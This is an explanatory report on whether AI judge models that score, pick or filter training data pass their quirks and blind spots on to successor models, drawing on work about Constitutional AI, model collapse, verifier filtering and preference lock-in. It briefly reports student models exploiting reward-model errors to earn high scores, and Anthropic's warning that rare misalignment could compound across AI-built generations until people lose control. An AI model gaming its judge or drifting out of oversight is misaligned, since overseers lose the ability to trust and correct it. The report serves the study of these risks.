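# Do AI overseers that train their successors pass on their own blind spots?

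## How AI models train later models, and what it means to pass on a blind spot

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns in two broad stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, its developers turn it into an assistant by giving it good answers to imitate and rewarding the better of its own attempts. At first, people supplied most of the material for post-training. Contractors wrote sample answers and marked the better answer in each pair they were shown. Earlier AI models now do much of this work.

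In this report, the judge model is the one whose scores, choices or filtering decide what another model learns from, and the student model is the one that learns. When the student later helps train its own successor, the models form a line, and each model in the line is one generation. If a judge has an odd preference or regularly misses some kind of mistake, does its student end up with the same preference and make those mistakes? If so, do they fade, hold steady or grow over later generations?

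### One prompt through the pipeline

Training on AI feedback goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. The only human guidance on harm was a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. One of the paper's prompts asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it can illustrate each job that an earlier model does for a later one.

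A model's first job in training a later model is to write training examples. An existing model answered the wifi question obligingly and recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told the same model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. The researchers kept the prompt and the rewrite as a training example and dropped the first answer and the critique. They ran four such rounds of critique and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

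The judge then receives the wifi conversation, two candidate answers marked A and B, and a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. One principle tells it to pick what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The judge must complete the line "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability it gives each letter. If it gives B a probability of 90%, the preference for B in the training data is 90%. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so even the original version was only partly automatic. Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models rated them more harmless than models trained on human labels.

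Filtering requires less of the model, which reads each example and either keeps it or discards it. The wifi rewrite might be one of a million such examples. If it contains working instructions between its warnings and the filter misses them, the student will learn to imitate those instructions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes automated tools that filter examples meant for imitation.

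### How the student learns from it

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. The student receives a prompt with a finished answer, and training makes each successive word of that answer more probable. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of the roughly 731,000 rewrites, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The student copies everything in the examples, including things nobody meant to teach, such as an apologetic opening phrase if the rewrites tend to share one.

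Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fine-tuning. The student model writes five answers to each prompt, and a judge model picks its most and least favoured. Fine-tuning trains the student to imitate only the favourite, while DPO pushes the student toward the favourite and away from the least favoured answer. The judge writes none of the text that the student learns from. Each pair carries only one bit of information, which is the judge's choice of winner, but the DPO runs used up to 30,000 pairs, so a slight bias unrelated to quality could have a large effect if it recurred across them.

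Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores does away with the fixed pile of answers. The student writes several fresh answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. Then the student writes again. (Bai and colleagues put another model in between: they trained a reward model, which gives a score standing in for the collected preferences, and let that do the scoring.) Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, use a now standard recipe with eight answers per prompt. What counts in it is each answer's standing within its group:

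advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven answers to the wifi question score 5 and the eighth scores 9. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 1.32. The eighth answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each, so the student moves toward the eighth. The arithmetic is the same whether the judge gave the 9 for the answer's advice or for a phrase it tends to score highly. Only differences within the group count, so if all eight answers share a mistake, the scores can't move the student away from it.

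### How much of this work models do now

Anthropic's documents have become more explicit about the use of models to write training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the document for the Claude 4 models of 2025, which lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among the training sources but doesn't specify what generated it. The September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models", and Anthropic's Transparency Hub uses the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a European Union disclosure form for Claude Opus 5, adds that some of the models that wrote training data were never on the market. A public model could therefore pick up a habit from a model that nobody outside the company has used.

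The newest models also do this work. Anthropic's April risk update says the company uses Mythos Preview heavily for data generation, among other internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the same about two later systems, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

On filtering, the September system card mentions classification as one of several cleaning methods. The April update reports that a related safeguard, a check for faulty training tasks before training starts, caught numerous problems but missed some, and that Anthropic had not measured how effective it was.

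The documents contain the least detail about scoring. The European form lists preference data for reinforcement learning but doesn't identify whose preferences they are, and the system card shows that crowd workers still select preferred answers. For the wider field, Kim and Choi name the AI judge and the group-of-eight recipe as the two methods that much of post-training now relies on. More automation is probably coming. After experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment failures, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that automating the part of post-training that shapes a model's conduct could soon become practical.

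The share of the data that comes from models is unknown. The European form has a question about whether a company used synthetic data, and Anthropic's answer gives no amount. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the undisclosed facts about Mythos 5. All these documents concern a single company, and its rivals may work differently.

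Inheritance means that a trait of the judge or predecessor appears in the student because of the training. According to the April update, training on a model's outputs across a wide range of conversations is "known to often transfer propensities" to future models. So Anthropic treats inheritance as an established fact to plan around, at least when a model writes the training data. This leaves open how strong inheritance is, whether a judge's scores alone can produce it, and what happens over many generations.

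### Quirks and blind spots

A quirk is a judge's preference for something unrelated to quality. In Constitutional AI, for example, when Bai and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning for too long, the student began adding boilerplate comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no, explained why, and then called the questioner "valued and worthy exactly as you are". The researchers attributed this to overtraining, meaning that past a certain point the student was raising its score without improving its answers.

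This sort of fault is easy to find, because anyone who reads a few dozen answers will notice the phrase, and a text search can count it. Once the researchers had seen the overreaction, they could work on it, for instance by rewriting the principles to discourage overreactive answers. They also found a related fault in the judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%, and students trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the preferences to between 40% and 60% helped. Magistrali and colleagues list other known biases of AI judges, such as favouring an answer for its position in the prompt, its length, or its resemblance to the judge's own writing.

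A blind spot is a kind of error that the judge fails to notice and so fails to penalise. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* contains a good example, though it presents the example as a success. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic found in retrospect that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but about two thirds would have passed both the engineers and the reviewer. If a judge with the same gaps scored a student's code during training, the student would not be penalised for writing such bugs.

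Anthropic could calculate that fraction only because each incident led back to a bug, and those bugs gave it a list to test the reviewer against. The list leaves out bugs that never caused an incident, so the reviewer's true miss rate could be higher or lower than two thirds. More generally, a judge's own scores cannot reveal its blind spots, because a missed error and a correct answer look the same in them. Measuring blind spots requires a separate list of errors, drawn from an answer key, real-world failures, or mistakes planted on purpose.

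A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers share a blind spot. Ecologists estimate fish populations from two incomplete searches by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, and the same method can estimate the number of bugs in a program. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 40 of which neither reviewer can see. If each reviewer finds 30 of the other 60, and both find 15 of the same bugs, the estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 bugs. This leaves out the 40 bugs that neither can see, and nothing in the reviewers' results shows that the estimate is too low.

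Checks within a single family of models have this problem. In the same essay, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. That judge could see whether the user had needed to correct the work, which gave it some outside evidence that a judge scoring a single answer lacks.

### A yardstick for growth and decline

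A small formula keeps the possibilities apart. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented:

b(n+1) = r·b(n) + s

The amount of the unwanted trait in generation n is b(n), such as the number of answers in a hundred that show it. Each model inherits a share r of the previous model's amount, and each new round of judging adds s, so b(n+1) = r × b(n) + s. If r = 0.8 and s = 2, a line of models that starts at b = 0 rises to 2, then 0.8 × 2 + 2 = 3.6, then 4.88. The increases shrink because each generation loses a fifth of a growing amount but gains a constant 2. The trait levels off at b = 10, where the loss equals the gain. For any r below 1, it levels off at s / (1 − r) regardless of the starting level, so with the same r and s, a line that began at 50 would also come down to 10.

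| | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, s = 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.88 | 8.9 | levels off at 10 |
| r = 1.1, s = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.2 | 6.62 | 31.9 | grows without limit |
| r = 0.8, s = 0 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 1.1 | fades to nothing |

If r is above 1, each increase is larger than the last. If r is exactly 1, the trait grows by 2 each generation. Neither kind of growth has a limit in the formula, but a real share of answers cannot exceed 100%, so in practice growth would stop there. If s is zero and r is below 1, the trait shrinks toward zero from whatever level the first model had.

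Three views of AI succession correspond to these cases. The first is that errors grow with each generation, which means r is 1 or more. This view draws on research into model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-made data. The second is that successive models settle on the judge's own outlook. In that case r is below 1 and s is above zero, so the judging determines where the trait settles, whatever the first model was like. The third is that outside data and checks keep both r and s low, so the trait fades or settles at a tolerable level.

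In the formula, a quirk mostly increases s, because the judge rewards the trait anew each time. A blind spot keeps r high, because the judge leaves in place an inherited error that it might otherwise have removed.

Keeping s constant also assumes that the same judge trains every generation. If each model judges its own successor, a model with more of the trait will plausibly reward more of it. Replacing s with c·b(n) to represent this gives b(n+1) = (r + c)·b(n). With r = 0.8 and c = 0.3, the trait grows by 10% every generation, though neither value looks alarming on its own.

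An experiment with one round and a clean student can measure s but not r. Adding a second round under the same judge gives r as well. In the first row of the table, the trait rose by 2 and then by 1.6, so r is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8.

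## The view that errors grow with each generation

Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes three possible futures for AI development, and its warning about errors concerns the third. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set research directions and judge the results, and Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. In the third, AI systems build their own successors and people do little besides oversight and checking.

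Today's models are misaligned on rare occasions, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. If models build their successors, those occasions could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The essay's figures suggest why understanding could fall behind. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and human review of code had already become a bottleneck. Anthropic adds that people may fail to build the tools that would show which trend they are on. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organisations, and eventually societies, need ways to verify that the work of AI systems is correct and matches human intentions.

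The essay also allows for better outcomes. Models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people have not solved. If they can't, they might be wise enough to stop. A little evidence supports the first possibility. In an experiment from April 2026, Anthropic tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

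In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) argues that Anthropic understates the risk. Systems that keep rewriting their own algorithms could become unreadable to the people meant to monitor them.

Neither text gives a mechanism or a rate, and "compound" can mean two different things. If the first model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations, and each generation adds another 0.1 points while nothing removes the old errors, the 50th model misbehaves in 5% of conversations and the 70th in 7%. The rate could instead grow by 10% per generation, as it did in the earlier example of a judge that rewards its own faults, but only if errors produce more errors. The 50th model would then misbehave in about 11% of conversations and the 70th in about 72%.

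### Model collapse

The best-known feedback loop of this kind is model collapse, which involves no judge. The standard account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases, or "tails", of the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies very little.

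The main cause is sampling error. A word that makes up a thousandth of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. A successor that learns only from that sample will never use the word, and later generations cannot recover it. Another cause, expressivity error, arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two humps, however many samples it gets. Finally, the learning procedure has biases that distort the result even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. These biases are the closest thing to a quirk in this account, since the same bias could push every generation the same way.

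Shumailov and colleagues tried the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text. The first model, trained on real data, scored 34. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote muddled architectural history, and the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

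The later models drifted toward sentences to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which is the loss of variety that the theory predicts. They also wrote some sentences that the first model would almost never have produced. So the loop adds new errors as well as losing old knowledge, and these new errors are the experiment's best support for the view that errors grow.

### A bell curve that narrows

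The simplest case of collapse can be worked out by hand. It starts with a bell curve of variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). In each generation, a new bell curve is fitted to n samples drawn from the previous one.

The usual fit takes the average of the samples as the new mean, and their average squared distance from that mean as the new variance. This comes out slightly too small, because the samples' own average always sits closer to them than the true mean does. In full:

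sum of squared distances from the sample mean = sum of squared distances from the true mean − n × (sample mean − true mean)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is n × σ²/n = σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives

expected new variance = σ² × (n − 1)/n

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the same factor for the first fit. Each later fit starts from the previous curve, so the factor applies again, and after k generations the expected variance is σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^k. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation, leaving about 90% after 10 generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

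Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because the changes multiply across generations. A quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall by 50% keeps the same average, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. Most runs therefore shrink, while a few very large ones keep the average constant. With n = 100 and the corrected estimate, the median run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations.

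Model collapse is slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and language models train on enormous samples. The paper also shows that a word that occurs 100 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, which is far more generations than any line of AI models has had.

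Variance may be the wrong thing to measure, though. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, agree that it usually falls too slowly to matter in practice. They trained a series of image generators, the first on 32,768 small photographs and each later one only on its predecessor's pictures. Early models made new pictures, but after several generations the models could only copy images from their training set. The pictures had bunched into many tight clusters while their overall range stayed fairly stable, so a check on variance would have missed much of the damage.

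All these loops discard the original data, and Turgeman and Tirer prove for the bell curve that adding any fixed share of real data to each round prevents the collapse. A bigger limitation for the question of inherited blind spots is that nothing in the loop prefers one output to another, so model collapse shows that errors can build up over generations but not that a judge's preferences do. When Suresh and colleagues ran the bell-curve loop 25 times with n = 100, the spread headed to zero every time, but the means ended up in different places. In the version with words, the only survivor is determined by chance, and each word's probability of surviving equals its share of the original data. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) make the same distinction between collapse, which always makes a model worse, and the passing on of a particular trait, which may be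 harmless. They list it as an open question whether such traits last over many rounds.

### A judge whose taste follows the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of a training loop in which the judges are human users whose preferences change. In each round, a model produces a batch of outputs, users pick the ones they like, and the next model trains on those picks. The outputs users see gradually alter what they like. As evidence of this effect, the paper cites research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the topic they were writing about.

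Each output x has a reward r(x) between −1 and 1, which measures how well its features match the users' current taste. When users choose from a very large batch, the model's next distribution follows a simple rule:

new share of x ∝ old share of x × e^(τ·r(x))

The number τ sets how choosy the users are. Suppose τ is 5 and two answers each make up half of the output, but users rate one 0.1 higher than the other. The odds in favour of the higher-rated answer then grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, every round. After ten rounds, it makes up 99.3% of the output. This happens even if the users' taste never changes. With a fixed judge, the highest-rated answer comes to dominate whatever mix of answers the first model gives.

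The second rule moves the taste:

new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new model's output

Now common answers become better liked, which makes them more common still. If the training data contain only the users' picks, any answer could end up as the only one the model produces and the only one users want. Which answer wins depends on which has the advantage at the start. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". For the view that errors grow, this is more worrying than model collapse, because a small accident in an early generation could decide where the line of models ends up, and the judge would approve of the result.

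The proof guarantees lock-in only when the users' taste is already close to the eventual winner and the winner already makes up more than three quarters of the output. When the process starts further from that outcome, the evidence is experimental. The researchers took an image generator that drew ten kinds of object about equally often, and used a formula to simulate users who at first wanted only airplanes. Over 20 rounds, airplanes rose from about 10% of the pictures to more than 95%. When the simulated users wanted cats at first, the model moved toward cats.

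These runs are good evidence that a strong preference can take over a model quickly, but poor evidence that a changing judge matters, because the judge hardly changed. With β at 0.01, the judge retained more than 80% of its original taste after 20 rounds, and the model was moving toward that taste anyway. A fixed judge would probably have produced nearly the same curves. When Wei and colleagues varied β, it mainly affected how fast the taste drifted, and the lock-in looked much the same.

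The researchers also studied what happens when each round mixes in real data, meaning examples that the model did not make. With enough of it, the line of models has only one possible end point and reaches it from any start. By the paper's own constants, this is guaranteed only if model-made data is less than a sixth of the mix, even when users are barely choosy. For users as choosy as the simulated ones, the limit is around one part in ten billion. The researchers say that these constants describe the worst case, and their experiments went much better. With 90% real data, the ten kinds of object stayed close to equally common for all 20 rounds, whether the users started out wanting airplanes or cats.

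Smaller amounts of real data helped less, but the choice of data also mattered. When real data made up half of the total and was spread evenly over the ten kinds, four kinds that the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% of the output. When it made up only a third but was chosen to favour those four, they ended at between 8% and 11%.

### From human users to AI judges

Users' taste changes because they keep reading what the model writes. An AI judge normally doesn't change while it scores answers, but its developers may replace it with a newer model, perhaps one that it helped to train. The result carries over only if the new judge rewards what it tends to write. It might not, since a model could start overusing a phrase without rewarding it in other models' answers. If it does, replacing the judge would create stronger feedback than anything in the experiments. Human taste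 moved by 1% per round there, while a new judge would replace the old judge's taste entirely (β = 1).

For errors to lock in, the next model must also learn mostly from the judge's picks. In the equations that produce lock-in, a model inherits everything from its predecessor's output. That assumption doesn't fully hold if a developer pretrains each new model on human text or pays people to compare some of the answers.

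Even if all this holds, the result applies more to quirks than to blind spots. Wei and colleagues show that when two outputs have identical features, selection doesn't distinguish between them or lock in on either one. The same applies to a correct answer and an answer with an error the judge can't see, so the judging doesn't favour the error.

Blind spots could grow when developers keep retraining a reward model on the outputs of the model it trains, its student. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this setup in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The student finds bad answers that the reward model scores too highly and produces more of them. Feedback on those answers then reinforces the errors that earned them high scores. This happens even though the underlying human preferences stay fixed. The setup is close to a line of AI judges, but the student never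 takes over the reward model's job. Gauthier and colleagues prevented the collapse by penalizing the student's influence over the reward model's next version, both in controlled settings and in a training pipeline for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

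## The view that the line settles on the judge's own outlook

The second view assumes a judge that stays the same while its students change. Each round moves the student closer to what the judge believes or likes, until the judge has nothing left to correct. The student ends up with the judge's faults, but those faults don't grow any further. In the equation b(n+1) = r·b(n) + s, this is the case where r is below 1 and s is above zero.

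In one version of the mathematics behind this view, a judge with a mistaken belief leads its students to the same mistake. In the other, a judge with a slight preference can lead them to produce only one kind of answer.

### A judge with a belief

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out the first version for linear models. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a case by a weight and adding up the results. To predict a flat's rent, for example, it might multiply the floor area by one weight and the building's age by another. In symbols:

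y = x·θ* + noise

Here x is the list of features and θ* is the list of unknown true weights. The first model estimates the weights from real data. After that, each model generates new examples from its own weights plus random noise, the judge accepts or rejects each one, and the next model fits its weights to only the accepted examples.

The judge's beliefs form a ball. The centre, θc, is its best guess at the weights, and the radius R is how far from that guess the truth might lie. The judge accepts an example if

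|y − x·θc| ≤ R × ‖x‖ + an allowance for noise

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature list, treated as an arrow. In other words, an example passes if some set of weights inside the ball could explain it, give or take the noise. Yi and colleagues assume that the true weights lie somewhere in the ball, but its centre can be wrong. The distance from the centre to the truth is the judge's bias.

Successive students' estimates move to the centre of the ball, even though the judge treats all of it as plausible. An example with a single number shows why. Suppose a quantity has a true average of 100, and individual values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10. The judge accepts values from 90 to 130, so its centre is 110. A student that starts with exactly the right average generates values around 100, and the judge rejects the 16% that fall below 90 but almost none at the top. The accepted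 values average 102.8, and this becomes the next student's estimate. The next batch scatters around 102.8, the judge again rejects more low values than high ones, and the estimate rises again. It stops rising at 110, where the judge rejects equally from both sides.

| Judge accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 130 | 100 | 102.8 | 104.7 | 106.0 | 109.4 | 110 |
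| 100 to 120 | 100 | 107.2 | 109.2 | 109.8 | 110.0 | 110 |

The judge in the second row is stricter but has the same centre. It brings the student to 109.2 in two rounds, while the laxer judge needs nine. Near the centre, each round with the laxer judge leaves about 77% of the student's distance from 110. In terms of error from the true average, r = 0.77 and s = 0.23 × 10 = 2.3. For the stricter judge, r is 0.29 and s is 7.1. Both give s / (1 − r) = 10, which is the judge's own error. Greater strictness lowers r and raises s in step, so the student approaches the same final error faster.

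The general theorem has the same form. On average,

squared distance from the centre after k rounds ≤ ρ^(2k) × squared distance at the start + sampling noise

The judge's filtering makes ρ less than 1, so the first term shrinks toward zero. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit from round to round, the noise also vanishes and the students converge to the judge's centre. If the number stays constant, they keep fluctuating around it. Without a judge, ρ would be 1 and the students would not be drawn toward any particular point.

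The theorem requires a judge that rejects values that are too high as well as values that are too low. Yi and colleagues prove that if the judge has only one limit, the student's estimate never settles. For example, if the judge rejects values below 90 and accepts everything above, the average of the accepted values is always higher than the student's current average, and the estimate grows without limit. A judge that penalises answers for being too short but never for being too long might similarly make the student's answers longer and longer.

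### Early gains and later losses

Made-up examples contain no new information about the world, but training on them can still help because the judge adds information by rejecting some of them. The rejections reduce the variance of the student's estimate, which comes from chance in the original data, but they also pass on some of the judge's bias.

Suppose the first student averages 100 real measurements of the quantity above, which gives it an expected squared error of 1. The judge accepts values from 82 to 122, so its centre is off by 2. By the paper's formula for a single round, the expected squared error falls to about 0.8 if generated data is plentiful, because the judge removes more variance than it adds bias. But over many rounds the student moves to 102, where its squared error is 4, four times the original. Someone who checked only after the first round would conclude that the method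 works.

The better the first student is, the more accurate the judge needs to be. With 100 real measurements, this kind of judge can be off by about 2.8 before the first round does harm, but with 10,000 the limit is about 0.28. A judge that helps a weak student may therefore damage a strong one. For a developer whose model is already good, this result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests.

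### What the experiments show

Yi and colleagues first simulated the linear model for 60 rounds, increasing the sample from 100 to 5,500. The judge's centre was at a distance of 1 from the true weights, and the students converged to that centre instead of the true weights. They converged faster when the judge was stricter. The students also moved to the centre when the researchers drew the features at random or changed the shape of the judge's range of beliefs.

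The second experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The student was a small image generator that began with only 500 real examples. The judge was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained on 60,000 real images. In each round, the judge kept the 10% of generated pictures of each digit that looked most real. The researchers measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. After 40 rounds, the best student had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a judge, the pictures degraded badly. With weaker judges, the student stopped improving early or got worse. When the student itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering did not improve FID.

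So a judge can pass on much of its knowledge, as well as its gaps, through accept-or-reject decisions alone. In a separate set of 50-round runs, Yi and colleagues also tracked a measure of how well the student accounts for real digits, including unusual ones. The measure improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, against 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). Meanwhile, the pictures kept getting sharper. The judge checked whether each digit looked real and could not detect that unusual handwriting was disappearing.

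The third experiment is the closest to a chatbot, but it tests this view the least. A small language model, SmolLM2-135M, wrote summaries of news articles. The judge kept the 12.5% that overlapped most in wording with human-written summaries, and the model trained on those. Over 15 rounds its scores rose and then levelled off, while training without the filter brought no clear gain. This supports the claim that students improve and then stop. It can't show whether a mistaken judge would pass its mistake on to a language model, because this judge had the human-written summaries to compare against. Only the simulation tests that directly, because it is the only experiment in which the researchers knew where the judge's centre was.

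Other work on language models also finds that gains run out. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, found that models trained on their own judgments approach a limit along an exponential curve, although in that study the judge changes along with the student. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that was trained on its own answers after a checking program approved them. The second round of training gained about a quarter as much as the first on easier tasks and just over half as much on harder ones. Both ratios are below 1, as this view requires, but two rounds are too few to locate the limit.

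### A judge with a taste

A judge often picks the answer it likes best from a few candidates, regardless of whether it is correct. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), with image generators in mind. Services such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the picks end up in datasets for later models. In their theory, the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^reward, where the reward is a fixed number for how much the judge likes that candidate.

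Suppose there are two types of answer, A and B, and the judge sees two answers at a time. When it sees one of each, it picks A 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. Let p be A's share of the student's output. Both candidates are A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The next student learns only from the picks, so A's new share is

p' = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p² + 1.2p(1 − p)

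The share starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 over the first three rounds. It reaches 0.89 after ten rounds and 0.99 after twenty. From then on, B's remaining share shrinks by about a fifth every round.

At the end, the judge would still pick B in 40% of mixed pairs, as it did at the beginning, but the student has almost stopped producing B. The student therefore settles on the judge's favourite rather than on the judge's taste, which would mean 60% A. A stronger taste leads to the same result sooner. If the judge picked A in 90% of mixed pairs, A's share would go from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.87 and 0.96 over three rounds. Even if A starts at 1% of the output, it takes over half in about 25 rounds with the 60% judge.

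A mistaken belief has a natural stopping point, because the judge rejects answers that overshoot 110. With a taste, the student stops changing only when the alternatives have run out. Ferbach and colleagues prove this in general. The average of e^reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it keeps rising as long as the student's answers differ in how much the judge likes them. In the limit, the student produces only top-scoring answers.

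They also ran the airplane experiment with a truly fixed judge. Each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and a selection rule favouring airplanes kept 2,500 of them. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. This supports the suspicion that users' changing taste contributed little to Wei and colleagues' later airplane results.

As in the theory of Wei and colleagues, selection doesn't change the proportions among tied answers, so an error the judge can't see ends up as common as it originally was among the answers the judge scores highest. Suppose half of a student's answers sound confident, and 30% of the confident answers and 10% of the others contain a hidden error. The student starts with errors in 20% of its answers. If the judge prefers confident answers, the rate rises to 30% and stops there, although the judge never rewarded the errors themselves.

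Another experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows this kind of side effect. The judge rewarded pictures of any of ten kinds of object, as long as an image classifier could label them with high confidence. Some kinds are easier to recognise than others, so the mix of objects became steadily more lopsided.

Ties may not hold as well in real training as they do in the theorem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on eight small base models with a reward that only separated valid outputs from invalid ones, so it favored no valid output over another. Yet under strong training, the variety of outputs fell almost to nothing as validity reached 99.6%.

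### How far the assumptions hold

The belief version assumes one true answer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may not have a single true model, and that their measure of error combines quality and variety into one distance. If a question has a hundred good answers, a student that always gives the same one has lost variety, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

Chatbots do seem to lose variety in this way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety and DPO reduces it. After such training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. Models also often reuse certain character names in stories, such as Elara for Google's Gemma models. These observations fit the prediction about taste, but they come from finished models,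 so they can't show whether more rounds would narrow the output further.

Both versions also assume one judge with one outlook, but developers usually combine several judges. Adding a second judge doesn't always help. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner selects first and the public selects from what is left. If the two have the same favourites, variety disappears faster than with one selector. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.

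Letting the judges take turns works better. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues' *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), each pick follows one of several tastes, chosen at random. The researchers repeated the picture experiment with ten kinds of object and measured variety by entropy, expressed here as an equivalent number of equally common kinds. With one taste, the output ended up with the variety of a single kind. With two equally weighted tastes, it kept the equivalent of three kinds, and with five, it kept 5.4.

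But the balance had to be fairly even. When 70% of the picks followed one taste and 30% followed the other, variety fell back to about one kind. The paper's idealised formula, which assumes that each taste gives no value to the other's favourites, predicts that the minority taste would have kept its 30% share. A developer who adds a second judge for a minority of the picks may therefore get much less protection than the formula predicts.

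The assumption of a fixed judge may not hold even if nobody replaces or retrains the judge, because its blind spot depends on whose work it is checking. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to check school maths solutions from student models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student, which had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger students making subtler mistakes. Stronger students also make fewer mistakes, so the total number of undetected errors needn't rise. But a line of improving students could still change the judge's blind spot.

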